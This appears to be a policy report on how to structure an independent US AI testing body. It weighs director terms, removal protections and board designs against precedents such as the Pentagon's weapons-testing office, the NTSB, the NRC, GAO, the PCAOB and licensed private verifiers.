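The last column assumes that every head serves a full term and that a successor starts immediately. For example, a director who started on July 1, 2027, would serve through one inauguration in a five-year term (January 2029), two in a six-year term (January 2029 and 2033), and three in a ten-year term (January 2029, 2033 and 2037).

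New presidents tend to fill posts early, so start dates are not spread evenly. A term that begins in the summer after an inauguration will span only one more, whether it lasts five years or six. That inauguration may also return the same president to office. And if the director has no legal protection from removal, a term that spans an inauguration helps only if the new president decides to keep the director.

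### One term or two?

A director who can get a second term has a reason to please whoever will decide on it, especially near the end of the first. A president can also remove such a director without a dismissal, by letting the first term end and not renewing it. A single term avoids both problems, though the director may still hope for a job with a developer. The comptroller general serves a single fifteen-year term.

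The main argument for renewal is that it keeps a good head in place. Abraham served two four-year terms as labor statistics commissioner. An early version of the FBI bill described by the Senate Judiciary Committee (1974) would have allowed the director a second ten-year term. Its sponsor, Senator Robert Byrd, also considered a five-year renewal before deciding that ten years was enough, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *A Bill to Extend the Term of the Incumbent Director* (2011).

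The 2011 report concerned Mueller. President Obama wanted him to stay two more years because of terrorist threats and changes elsewhere in the national security leadership. Congress passed a one-time exception, and the Senate reconfirmed him 100 to 0. Mueller had already testified that he served "at the pleasure of the president."

That mattered legally because Justice Department lawyers had long held that Congress may extend the term of an official whom the president can dismiss at will. If the official has for-cause protection, a later extension looks like Congress making the appointment itself, which the Constitution forbids. So if Congress gives CAISI's head for-cause protection, it should specify in the original law what happens when the term ends.

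### When the term runs out

A holdover clause lets a head stay on after the term expires until a successor takes office. No such clause covers the commissioner of labor statistics, and since 2001 the post has been vacant between commissioners for about nine months to just over two years at a time. Michael Huerta's term as head of the FAA ended in January 2018, and an acting head ran the agency for the next 19 months, during which both fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 Max happened.

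But a fixed term can become indefinite if the law lets an official stay on without limit until a successor takes office. Ellen Weintraub's term on the Federal Election Commission expired in 2007, and she stayed until 2025. A head who stays past the end of a term is also easier to pressure, because the president can replace them at any time by getting a successor into office. They may also lose legal protection against dismissal. In 1996 a federal appeals court held that a credit union regulator who had stayed past his term could be dismissed without cause, even if the law had protected him during his term.

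The law should also cover what happens when the head leaves early. Since a 2008 change, IRS commissioners' terms have followed fixed dates, and a new commissioner serves only the rest of the current term. That keeps the schedule predictable and stops a president from gaining extra years by replacing someone. But a commissioner who took office in December 2026 would need a new appointment after only about 11 months, and few AI researchers would leave a well-paid job for a term that short.

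For CAISI, Congress could write:

> The Director shall serve a single term of six years. When the term expires, the Director may remain until a successor takes office, but for no more than 180 days. A Director appointed to fill a vacancy shall serve a full term.

The example nomination commission would need up to 120 days to produce a new director, so this limit leaves two months to spare. The commission could also start before the term expired, because everyone would know the date.

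### Does a long term suit AI testing?

The technical demands on CAISI's head change much faster than those on most officials. A ten-year term beginning in January 2017 would still have been running in December 2026. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, five months into that term, so a director chosen for expertise at the start could easily have had outdated knowledge for most of it.

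This is less of a problem if the director mainly manages people and judges evidence while newer staff design the tests. Mueller took over the FBI a week before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and spent much of his tenure shifting its focus to counterterrorism. Frequent changes of leadership also have drawbacks. Comey, who supported Mueller's extension before succeeding him, told senators that "something is always lost in a transition."

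A term of five or six years is probably sensible. That is long enough to build difficult tests and run them on several generations of models, and it gives Congress a regular chance to ask whether the job needs different skills. A ten-year term would in principle make the director more independent, but few leading AI researchers would stay in a government post that long. If most directors left halfway through, it would not seem unusual when a president pushed one out.

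## What do other federal testing and safety bodies show about directors and boards?

A single director probably suits an AI testing body better than a board, because the body may have only about 30 days to test a model. But neither would do much to protect the body from a president who wants to weaken it. Since January 2025, the Trump administration has dismissed members of two safety boards and cut most of the staff of a weapons-testing office led by a single director.

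| | Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | National Transportation Safety Board | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | One director | Five members | Five commissioners |
| Fixed term | None | Five years | Five years |
| Party rule | President must disregard party | No more than three members from one party | No more than three members from one party |
| Dismissal under the statute | For any reason, which the president must give to Congress | For stated reasons only | For stated reasons only |
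| Main power | Reports on weapons tests | Investigates accidents and recommends changes | Licenses nuclear reactors |

After *Trump v. Slaughter*, courts may no longer enforce the limits on dismissal in the last two columns.

### The Pentagon's weapons tester

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether new weapons work under realistic combat conditions. The armed services run most of the tests, while the director's office reviews their plans, sends observers and writes its own assessment of the results.

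Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation at the Pentagon in 1983 because the officials who oversaw weapons tests also wanted the weapons to succeed. GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997) explains that this conflict of interest had led to inadequate tests and weapons that performed poorly in use. Senator Pryor, one of the law's sponsors, compared the old system to "students grading their own exams" in a 1995 Senate speech, *Operational Test and Evaluation*. Pentagon leaders objected vehemently to the new office, according to the Stimson Center's *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?*, but the Senate backed it by 91 votes to 5. The first director did not start work until 1985.

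Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the president nominates a civilian as director "without regard to political affiliation," and the Senate votes on the nominee. The president may dismiss the director for any reason but must tell both houses of Congress why. The director can speak to the defense secretary without anyone else's approval and is independent of the officials who buy weapons, but not of the secretary.

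The reporting rules are stronger than the rules on dismissal. The statute, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, requires the director to send an annual report to Congress and the secretary at the same time. The services may add comments in an appendix, but they can't delay the report by commenting late. The director may also see any Pentagon record the director considers necessary, whereas CAISI sees only what developers agree to share.

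GAO studied the testing of 13 weapon systems and concluded in 1997 that the effectiveness of the Pentagon's operational testing office rested on its right to report directly to Congress. The office had pushed for more testing in eight cases, and in five it had reached a different conclusion from the military service that wanted the weapon.

The office could not block production of the C-17 transport aircraft, but its extra testing made a problem with the aircraft hard to ignore. The Air Force was counting on C-17s to fly in close formation and drop a whole brigade of paratroopers. The office insisted on a trial with part of a brigade, which confirmed that the aircraft had limitations in this role. In October 1997 the Army still had not approved mass drops from C-17s flying close together.

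GAO was a sympathetic judge, since it had supported the 1983 bill and opposed later attempts to weaken the office. Program officials, by contrast, often thought the additional tests wasted time and money. But an earlier GAO study, *Quality of DOD Operational Testing and Reporting* (1988), found that tests under the office's oversight still tended to make weapons look better than they would in combat, so the statute evidently took years to have much effect.

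A director can report bad news for years even if the president can dismiss them at will. Michael Gilmore served from 2009 to 2017 and repeatedly criticized the F-35 fighter, the Pentagon's most expensive program. But he had a sizable staff and a defense secretary who let the office do its work.

### The cuts of May 2025

In 1995 a House committee tried to abolish the office by repealing its statute. The Senate objected unanimously, and the office survived. In 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed most of its staff with a memo.

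The memo of May 27, 2025, ordered the office to drop any work that was redundant or not required by law, and to cut its civilian staff to 30. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year and improve the armed forces' "lethality, readiness, and efficiency." He also ended contractor support within seven days and eliminated all but one senior executive post.

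Military Times reports that the office had 126 authorized civilian posts before the cuts, while the table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 89. The office lost about three-quarters of its posts by the first count, or about two-thirds by the second.

| Unit | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
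| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The number of weapons programs the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173 within a year. Some of that drop came from programs that had finished testing or that the Pentagon had canceled or merged, rather than from the cuts. GAO found that the reorganization made some processes simpler, but also that the remaining staff had to oversee programs outside their expertise and lost access to test data for about two months because a contractor managed the data. GAO warned of a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults, but it did not identify any case where this had happened.

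The same memo replaced the office's acting director, Raymond O'Toole, with a Navy official, Carroll Quade, according to NavyCRF's *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*. The president must explain a director's dismissal to Congress, but that duty probably didn't apply because O'Toole was only the acting director.

The law already said that the director "shall have sufficient professional staff," but that is hard to enforce because the official making the cuts can always claim that the remaining staff are enough. Congress responded to the cuts by also requiring the secretary to request an adequate budget for the office. In an August 2026 letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, argued that the Pentagon was not meeting the new requirement. A law for CAISI should therefore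 set a minimum number of technical staff, but the AI Security and Innovation Act sets only a maximum.

The Pentagon also took the office's annual reports off its public website. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) describes the questions this raised in Congress. The Pentagon argued that adversaries could use AI to combine unclassified details and map American weaknesses, according to Lebanon24's *البنتاغون يحجب تقارير اختبار الأسلحة*, an Arabic summary of an article in Responsible Statecraft. That concern is reasonable for some recent details, but the Pentagon removed 25 years of reports, and critics noted that some direct links still worked.

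Warren and Norcross wrote that Congress had always intended the public to see these reports. But the statute requires the director to send Congress an unclassified version and doesn't mention a website. The sponsors of an AI testing bill can avoid this gap by explicitly requiring publication.

### The National Transportation Safety Board

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation accidents and major accidents on railroads, highways and pipelines. It determines the probable cause and recommends changes, but it can't regulate anyone. In March 2026 it had nearly 1,250 open investigations.

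Career investigators do most of the technical work at the National Transportation Safety Board, but at least three of its five members must have technical or professional expertise in transportation safety. A member usually travels to a major accident to speak for the agency, and the members later vote on the final report. A member who disagrees with the report can add a dissent, which signals to outsiders that something may be wrong. In an agency run by a single director, no colleague of equal rank can object in public if the director softens a finding.

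The NTSB relies on persuasion, which can take years to work. It had long urged the FAA to require equipment that shows pilots the positions of nearby aircraft. The FAA said this was unnecessary, but changed its position after an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, according to FlightGlobal's *Firing of NTSB member Todd Inman comes amid battle in Washington*.

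President Trump dismissed Alvin Brown, the NTSB's vice chairman and a Biden appointee, in May 2025. Experts could not recall a similar earlier firing there, according to the Associated Press' *NTSB member says he was fired without explanation by the Trump administration* (2026). Brown challenged his removal in court, and a civil rights group filed a discrimination claim on his behalf. The White House said the dismissal was lawful and based on his performance.

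On March 6, 2026, the White House fired board member Todd Inman, who had spoken for the NTSB after the Washington collision, without giving him a reason. Three days later it cited reports of drinking on the job, harassment of staff, misuse of government resources and missed meetings, according to CBS News' *NTSB member who responded to D.C. midair crash fired by White House*. Inman denied all of it and called his removal "a political hit job." If the allegations were true, some would probably justify dismissal even under a strict for-cause rule. But the White House announced them only after firing him, so he had no chance to answer them beforehand.

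Limits on party membership did not protect Inman, a Republican whom Biden had appointed to a Republican seat with strong support from Republican senators. He had recently questioned whether the aircraft-tracking equipment was ready, while Congress was debating whether to require it, but there is no direct evidence that he lost his job for this.

The board kept working during these changes. It finished its report on the collision about a year after the accident, even though Brown's seat was empty for most of that time. The Senate confirmed his successor only in February 2026, nine months after his removal. If a body with a single director waited that long for a replacement, an acting head would make every decision in the meantime.

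A board can also lose so many members that it cannot act. NTSB Vice Chairman Michael Graham announced his retirement in August 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring* that his departure would leave three members unless another joined by October 2. The NTSB needs three members to do business, so losing one more would leave it unable to act.

Adding more members would not solve the problem. In April 2026 the administration fired all 22 current members of the board that oversees the National Science Foundation, according to a dismissed member in CBS News' *Trump administration fires independent board overseeing National Science Foundation* (2026).

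### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the best comparison for a body that would license AI models. A company can't build or run a commercial reactor without the NRC's permission. Congress created the NRC in 1974 by breaking up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. The Commerce Department would have a similar conflict if it licensed AI models.

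The commission's engineers review each application. A statutory committee of outside experts gives its own advice, mostly in public, and the commissioners decide the most important questions. The process is thorough but slow. NuScale applied for approval of a small reactor design at the end of 2016 and received final certification in January 2023. Most of that time went to technical review and rulemaking, so a single administrator might have taken nearly as long.

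After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a presidential commission recommended replacing the five members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) with one administrator. President Carter kept the NRC's five-member structure but gave its chair more control over the staff and the power to act alone in an emergency. This is a sensible compromise for decisions that can't wait for a vote.

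A strong chair can also weaken the board's main advantage, which is that its members check one another. In 2011 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspector general found that Chairman Gregory Jaczko had withheld information from some colleagues while stopping work on the proposed nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain. The other four commissioners, two from each party, complained to the White House about his leadership, and he announced his resignation the next year, so the board's check on its chair took far longer than 30 days.

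Trump fired Commissioner Christopher Hanson on June 13, 2025, with about four years left in his term. Hanson, a Democrat and former chair, said the president had acted without cause and contrary to the law. A White House spokeswoman defended the decision, saying that organizations work better when their leaders share the same goals. The statute does not permit removal for that reason, but after *Slaughter* this probably no longer matters.

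The White House has also gained influence over the commission's rules. A February 2025 executive order requires agencies like the NRC to send significant draft rules to the White House budget office for review before publishing them. A second order, in May 2025, required the NRC to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months and to finish a wholesale revision of its regulations by November 2026. It also required the commission to reduce the outside experts' role to the legal minimum.

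Deadlines can be a fair response to slow licensing. But the White House can also change draft rules when it reviews them, without dismissing anyone, so neither a board nor a for-cause rule would prevent this kind of influence. The February order covers rules, not the technical findings in each reactor's safety review. Congress could make a similar distinction for AI by letting the White House comment on general testing policy but forbidding it to edit individual results.

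### One director or several members?

Speed is the clearest advantage of a single director, who can change a test plan in an afternoon. Boards can move quickly when they have to. Six weeks after the Washington collision, the NTSB urgently recommended restricting helicopter flights near the airport, but an AI testing body might have less time than that.

Boards usually provide more continuity because their members' terms end in different years, but if one of five seats opens each year, a new president can still fill a majority in less than three years without dismissing anyone. At the Pentagon's testing office, senior deputies provided much of the same continuity by keeping the office running when directors and administrations changed. Hegseth eliminated their posts, which may have harmed continuity more than the change of acting director did.

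A board could bring together specialists in cybersecurity, biology and AI evaluation, since no single director can be an expert in all three. However, the people who design and run the tests need this knowledge more than the body's leaders do. After losing staff, the Pentagon office had gaps in its knowledge of electronic warfare that a board of five generalists would not have filled.

Secrecy favors a single director, because every board member would need access to unreleased models and perhaps to classified details of attacks. The board could give only some members access to the most sensitive results, but the others would then be voting on evidence they hadn't seen. Each member would also have to meet the rules on owning shares and past employment, so a five-member board would need five people without serious conflicts of interest from a small pool of experts.

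Directors and boards are most closely matched on resistance to pressure. A White House official who wants to soften a report has to persuade just one person if a director runs the agency. With a board, the official has to persuade a majority, and any member can refuse and tell Congress. But if the president can dismiss members freely, removing one may be enough to make the others cautious. A board makes interference more likely to become public, but its honest members may still lose their jobs.

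### Quorum and supermajority rules

The Congressional Research Service suggests two ways for Congress to restrain a president who can dismiss a board's members: a quorum rule and a supermajority rule, which requires more than a simple majority of votes. Both can force the parties to cooperate, but the Service warns that they may also make an agency slow or unable to act.

Suppose a board has three members from the president's party and two from the other party. The table shows what the president's party can do without the other party's votes.

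| Members in office | Quorum of three, simple majority | Four votes always needed | Two-thirds of members in office |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | Can act alone | Needs one vote from the other party | Needs one vote from the other party |
| Three, after the president dismisses both opponents | Can act alone | Can't act | Can act alone |
| Two, after one more member leaves | Can't act | Can't act | Can act alone |

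If the law requires the votes of two-thirds of the members in office, the president can get around the requirement by dismissing two opponents. A fixed requirement of four votes prevents this, but the president can then stop the board's work by dismissing the same two people. The Senate can also stop the work by refusing to confirm new members.

Boards have gone without a quorum for long periods. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, lacked one from January 2017 to March 2022, and thousands of cases piled up. The National Labor Relations Board decided nearly 600 cases with only two members. In 2010 the Supreme Court ruled that the board needed at least three members to exercise its powers, which put all those decisions in doubt.

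A rule that makes action difficult works best when inaction is safe. A licensing body could use such a rule for votes to weaken its safety standards, because the old standards would stay in force if the vote failed. The rule is a poor fit for a testing body, because too few votes would mean no test or no report, which a developer or the president may want.

Congress could reverse the effect by requiring four votes to withhold a finding and none to release it. The staff's report would then go out on schedule even if the board had lost most of its members. The law would still need an exception for details that could help an attacker, which a national security official could remove under written rules.

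### Thirty days with an unreleased model

Executive Order 14409 asks developers for at most 30 days, and the testing body's staff would have to finish both the tests and the report in that time. None of these three bodies normally completes a major evaluation or investigation that quickly, so their records are only a rough guide to how a board would handle a 30-day evaluation.

Board meetings would take up some of the 30 days. The Government in the Sunshine Act generally requires a week's public notice before a meeting if the Senate has confirmed most of the board's members. If such a board met separately to approve the test plan, a major change to it and the final report, the notice periods could cover 21 days. Staff could keep testing in the meantime, and the members could shorten the notice or vote in writing. But waiting for the board might still delay a change that staff needed the same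 day.

A missed deadline would usually help the developer. Under a voluntary system, a developer can release its model on day 31 whether or not the board has voted. Even under the American AI Security Act, a developer could generally go ahead if the government missed its deadline. A deadlocked board would therefore have much the same effect as one that approved every model.

A better arrangement is for one director to run the tests and sign the report, with a small expert panel to check the work. The panel could approve general testing methods before a model arrived, so its meetings wouldn't use up the 30 days. During a test, the director would have to tell the panel within a day about any decision to drop a hazard from the testing or cut a planned test short. Members could object in writing but could not stop the work.

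The panel would receive the final report at the same time as the developer and could publish a dissent within a week, leaving out dangerous details. Each member could write separately, so the panel would need no quorum. If the president dismissed the whole panel, the director could still finish the test, but nobody outside the office would be checking it.

A licensing body would need a somewhat different division of work. A board could set the safety standards and hear appeals, since those decisions allow more time for argument. One official should handle emergencies, as the NRC's chair can, and the board could review that official's orders within a few days. The FRONTIER Act already gives emergency power to one person, the commerce secretary, but provides no board to review the secretary's orders.

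## Could the body sit under Congress or outside government?

Congress could take AI testing out of the executive branch, but the testers would probably lose access to models, secrets or steady funding. An office under Congress could have a head whom the president can't dismiss. But it could only test and report, and developers would have little reason to give it unreleased models. Bodies outside government can often pay better than a federal agency, but most rely on a federal department or the developers for money or access.

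### The Government Accountability Office

GAO is the obvious model for a testing office under Congress. It has nearly 3,000 employees and a budget of more than $900 million, according to *Trump's pick to lead watchdog says he's no 'stooge'*, an Associated Press story published by WFTV. Its head, the comptroller general, serves a single 15-year term.

Only Congress can start the removal of a comptroller general, either by impeachment or by a joint resolution passed after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. Title 31 of the U.S. Code allows a joint resolution on five grounds: permanent disability, inefficiency, neglect of duty, malfeasance, and a felony or conduct involving moral turpitude. The president must sign the resolution, or two-thirds of each chamber must override a veto. Congress has never removed a comptroller general.

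This security has practical value. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, President Trump's cost-cutting group, tried to place a team inside GAO, and GAO refused, according to former comptroller general David Walker's article in The Hill, *Choosing the next comptroller general is too important*. But the same protection makes a bad appointment hard to undo. If the Senate confirms Eric Ueland, the White House budget official whom Democrats oppose, he could serve until late 2041. Walker suggests cutting the term to ten years, which would still be long for the head of a body that tests AI.

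GAO starts most of its audits because a committee asks for one or a law requires it. Its staff collect records and interview officials, and a colleague from outside the team checks the draft against the evidence. The audited agency then usually has up to 30 days to comment, and GAO prints the comments with its report. The process is careful but often takes many months, and the comment period alone could last as long as the government's access to an unreleased model under the 2026 executive order.

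Federal agencies must give GAO the records it needs. If an agency refuses, the comptroller general can make a written request, wait 20 days, report the refusal to Congress and eventually sue. The law exempts some intelligence records. It also exempts a record if the president or the White House budget director certifies that disclosing it would seriously impair the government's work.

These powers have limits in practice. In 2002 a federal judge dismissed GAO's suit for records of Vice President Cheney's energy task force, and Congress didn't strengthen GAO's right to sue until 2017. CREW reports that the budget office's general counsel, whom Congress can't dismiss, has said the office will cooperate only when GAO's investigations don't "unduly impede" the president's agenda.

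### Why an office under Congress could not halt a model

The Supreme Court set the main limit on such an office in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986). The case concerned a 1985 law that aimed to eliminate the federal deficit through automatic spending cuts. Each year, the president's and Congress's budget offices would estimate the deficit and calculate the cuts. The comptroller general would review their figures and report his own conclusions, and the president then had to order the cuts in that report.

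The Court struck down the comptroller general's role by seven votes to two. Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that Congress can't execute the laws itself, so it can't give that job to an official it can remove. He didn't think the five listed grounds for removal limited Congress enough, because it could use a word like "inefficiency" to punish "actual or perceived transgressions of the legislative will."

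The comptroller general's report under the 1985 law counted as executing the law because he used his own judgment in writing it and the president had to obey the result. An office under Congress could therefore test a model and publish its findings, but Congress probably could not require developers to withdraw any model that failed the office's tests. Licensing models or ordering a halt would raise the same problem, so an executive branch official would have to make those decisions. After *Slaughter*, the president could almost certainly dismiss that official at will.

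Congress expected a challenge to the 1985 law and included a fallback, under which a joint committee would turn the budget offices' figures into a resolution for both chambers to vote on. The Court let the fallback take effect. An AI law could similarly provide that a test result becomes advice to the commerce secretary if a court rules that it cannot bind developers.

### Getting the models

GAO has little power over private companies. It can subpoena records from outside the government only when a law or an agreement already gives it access, as with many federal contractors. Congress would have to create a new power to demand access to frontier models, and the courts might limit that power. Committees can compel evidence that helps them legislate, but the Supreme Court has long held that Congress has no general power to investigate private affairs. A study of what new models can do, carried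 out before a vote on AI regulation, would probably count as helping Congress legislate. Testing every model before its release looks much more like regulation than like gathering evidence for legislation.

Enforcement would also be difficult. Congress relies on the Justice Department to prosecute people who defy its subpoenas, and a civil suit could take far longer than 30 days. So an office under Congress would probably need developers' consent, and it would have less to offer them than CAISI, which can bring in the security agencies and may have some influence with the administration. Developers might also fear leaks, because the Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in debate. But the Freedom of Information Act doesn't apply to Congress or GAO, so a rival company could not use it to request the office's files.

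The office could test released models without anyone's permission. But it would usually have access only to the public version, with its safeguards on, and any warning would come too late to affect the launch.

Classified work would also depend on the president's cooperation. Some GAO staff have security clearances and audit secret programs, but the executive branch grants those clearances and decides how much intelligence to share. The NSA could refuse to lend the office the kind of specialists who helped interpret the o1 tests.

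Congress might be slow to equip the office, judging by its computer rules. NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (2026) reported that Senate staff may use three AI chat services but not agents such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code. The Senate has a reasonable security motive, since an agent with access to its files could expose private data. A testing office would run models on isolated machines, which should reduce that risk, but someone in Congress would still have to approve them.

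GAO is better suited to auditing a company's precautions than to running its models. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have asked GAO to audit the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, according to Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress passed a law in 1972 creating the Office of Technology Assessment to advise it on scientific and technical questions, but later closed the office. Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw the office and appointed its director for a six-year term. With fewer than 200 staff, it produced about 750 studies on subjects ranging from acid rain to missile defense.

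Republicans won control of both chambers in the 1994 elections and promised to cut Congress's own spending. The office cost about $22 million a year. Critics said that its reports took too long and duplicated work done elsewhere, and some conservatives still resented its skeptical studies of President Reagan's missile defense program. Congress stopped funding the office, which closed in September 1995, but never repealed the 1972 law.

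The evenly divided board gave neither party control of the reports, but it could not save the office in a budget vote. CAISI also depends on Congress for money, but an administration that values its work can request more funding and threaten to veto cuts. A small office under Congress might have no such defender, and many members would have reasons to dislike its findings, such as having a developer's data center in their district.

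A team inside GAO would be somewhat safer. GAO expanded its technology assessments in 2019, and ending that work would take a more deliberate decision than defunding a small separate office. But in 2025 House appropriators proposed cutting GAO's own funding almost in half, although Congress eventually kept it level.

### The fight over the Register of Copyrights

Even if Congress puts an office in the legislative branch, a president may claim control over it. The register of copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, runs the Copyright Office within the Library of Congress. On May 8, 2025, President Trump fired the librarian of Congress, Carla Hayden. The next day, the Copyright Office released an early version of a report on AI. Its recommendations allegedly displeased Trump, according to SCOTUSblog, and the White House dismissed Perlmutter on May 10.

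Perlmutter sued, and a divided federal appeals court let her stay while the case continued. It found her dismissal "likely unlawful" because only the librarian may appoint or remove the register (Publishers Weekly's *On Appeal, Copyright Chief Shira Perlmutter Keeps Her Job* (2025)). The dissenting judge, Justin Walker, compared her case to Trump's dismissal of a member of the National Labor Relations Board, which the Supreme Court had allowed for the time being (Roll Call's *Appeals court halts firing of Copyright Office head Shira Perlmutter* (2025)).

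On June 30, 2026, a day after *Slaughter* and *Cook*, the Supreme Court refused to let Trump remove Perlmutter for now. The Court said this was "not a ruling on the merits," according to IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Scraps Trump’s Bid to Oust Perlmutter for Now* (2026).

On September 21, a trial judge paused the case because pending legislation could have an "obvious effect" on the dispute (Moreno, *Copyright Chief Firing Fight Paused Over Pending Legislation*, 2026). The bill would let congressional leaders appoint the librarian and let the president choose the register. The House passed it in June and sent it to the Senate (Bloomberg Government, *House Passes Bill to Move Copyright Office to Executive Branch*, 2026). The administration has urged the appeals court to let it remove Perlmutter, arguing that *Cook* does not entitle her to stay (Law360, *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office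 Amid Appeal*).

The case is hard partly because the office has mixed duties. The legal scholar Blake Reid notes in *Slaughter, Cook, and Perlmutter* (2026) that the Copyright Office advises Congress but also makes some rules and decides small disputes, which *Slaughter* treats as executive power. Reid adds that the library's independence has always depended on presidents' restraint, because no law stops a president from dismissing the librarian. If the Senate confirms a new librarian who does what the president wants, that librarian can lawfully replace Perlmutter.

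A law that put AI testing under Congress could avoid both weaknesses by giving the office no power to make rules or decide cases and by letting a bipartisan group of congressional leaders appoint and dismiss the head. A president might still challenge the arrangement. Perlmutter has kept her job so far, but only through more than a year of litigation, which a small testing office might not be able to sustain while also evaluating models.

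### A private corporation under a federal agency

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is legally a private nonprofit corporation, but it regulates the firms that audit public companies. It sets standards for them, inspects their work and can punish them. Congress created it in 2002 after auditors failed to stop accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, appoints the board's five members to five-year terms and approves its rules and budget.

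PCAOB inspectors visit the largest audit firms every year, and smaller ones at least every three years. They choose a sample of a firm's audits and check whether the evidence supported the firm's conclusions. The board publishes part of each report, but it keeps criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret unless the firm fails to fix the problems within 12 months. An AI testing body could use a similar rule for dangerous flaws, with a much shorter deadline. The developer would have time to repair the model, and the public would learn about the flaw if the developer didn't fix it.

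Public companies and securities brokers fund the board through a compulsory fee, so it doesn't depend on annual votes in Congress. It can also pay far higher salaries than a normal agency. Large AI developers could pay a similar fee based on their revenue. Because the fee would be compulsory, a developer that disliked its test results could not withhold the money.

But the corporate form has not protected the board's members from politics. Since *Free Enterprise Fund*, the SEC has been able to dismiss them at will. It replaced the whole board in 2018, dismissed its chair in 2021, and asked the next chair, Erica Williams, to resign in July 2025. In January 2026 the SEC appointed a new chair and three new members. It also cut the board's 2026 budget by about 9 percent and the chair's salary by roughly half. The House voted in 2025 to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC, but the provision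 did not survive in the Senate.

The board has also had trouble with industry influence. In 2018 federal prosecutors charged several people over the leak of confidential inspection plans to KPMG, one of the largest audit firms. Some of them had left the board to work for KPMG, and one was still at the board when the leaks began. KPMG used the information to review the audits it expected inspectors to check. A similar leak could ruin an AI evaluation, because a developer with the secret questions could train its model to answer them.

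A PCAOB for AI would therefore solve the problems of pay and funding better than that of presidential control. If the commerce secretary could dismiss its members, they would be no more protected from removal than CAISI's director. If the secretary could not, the courts would probably treat the corporation as part of the government and apply the same removal rules they apply to agencies.

### Research centers and national laboratories

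The government also gets technical advice from about 40 federally funded research and development centers. A university, company or nonprofit runs each one under a long-term agreement with a federal agency. Contracting rules give the centers unusual access to government and company secrets. In return, they must avoid conflicts of interest and generally can't compete with private firms for other federal work. NIST already sponsors a center for cybersecurity, which MITRE runs. All but one of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories are such centers.

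The head of such a center works for the contractor, so a cabinet secretary can't dismiss them directly. But the agency can press the contractor to replace the head, or it can end the agreement. The Energy Department opened the contract for the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory to competition after security and management failures, and in 2006 the University of California lost sole control of the lab after more than 60 years. Those were legitimate reasons, but an agency could use the same power against a center that reported unwelcome results.

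The nuclear laboratories also have a useful rule that protects their directors' findings, even if a director later loses the job. Each year, the directors of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia assess whether the country's nuclear weapons are safe and reliable. By law, the energy and defense secretaries must send the directors' reports to the president "without change," and the president must forward them to Congress. The secretaries may add their own comments.

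The laboratories would bring to AI testing their supercomputers, security clearances and knowledge of nuclear weapons that few other places have. The Great American AI Act draft would have had NIST and the Energy Department build AI security testbeds with federal laboratories, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The laboratories can usually pay specialists more than the civil service does. But several of them use frontier models in their own research, so they have a reason to stay on good terms with developers. The sponsoring agency may also control publication, and a laboratory used to weapons work is unlikely to resist secrecy.

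### Licensed private verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would have private organizations do much of the checking. Its strictest rules would apply to developers that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI. Each would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess its safety plan, management and monitoring.

The U.S. House bill would give verifiers better access than CAISI has. A developer would have to provide unredacted records, staff interviews and access to its systems on request, and the verifier's report would have to describe any significant limits on that access. At least every six months, the verifier would send a report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes before the under secretary saw it. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a redacted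 version.

However, the verifier would mainly judge whether the developer's precautions are good enough. A verifier applying for a license must describe the benchmarks it plans to use, but the bill does not clearly require it to run its own tests on each model. The bill also defines precautions as adequate if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That would leave a private firm to weigh, say, faster drug discovery against a small chance of a deadly attack, a choice that elected officials are better placed to make.

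The biggest weakness is that the developer would choose and pay its verifier. Before Enron collapsed, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $52 million from the company in one year, more than half of it for non-audit work. The FRONTIER Act forbids tying an auditor's pay to the findings of a simpler annual audit, but it lets the under secretary set the conflict-of-interest rules for verifiers.

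The bill includes some safeguards. An applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry. The under secretary could order an extra assessment to check a verifier's findings. A verifier would generally lose its license if models it had approved turned out to be too dangerous, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix.

Fathom, an advocacy group that promotes private verification, argues that competing verifiers would keep improving their methods. They might, but they would also compete for developers' business, and the bill's section on verification doesn't limit how often a developer may switch verifiers. Congress could reduce the pressure to be lenient by having the under secretary assign verifiers and pay them from a fee on developers.

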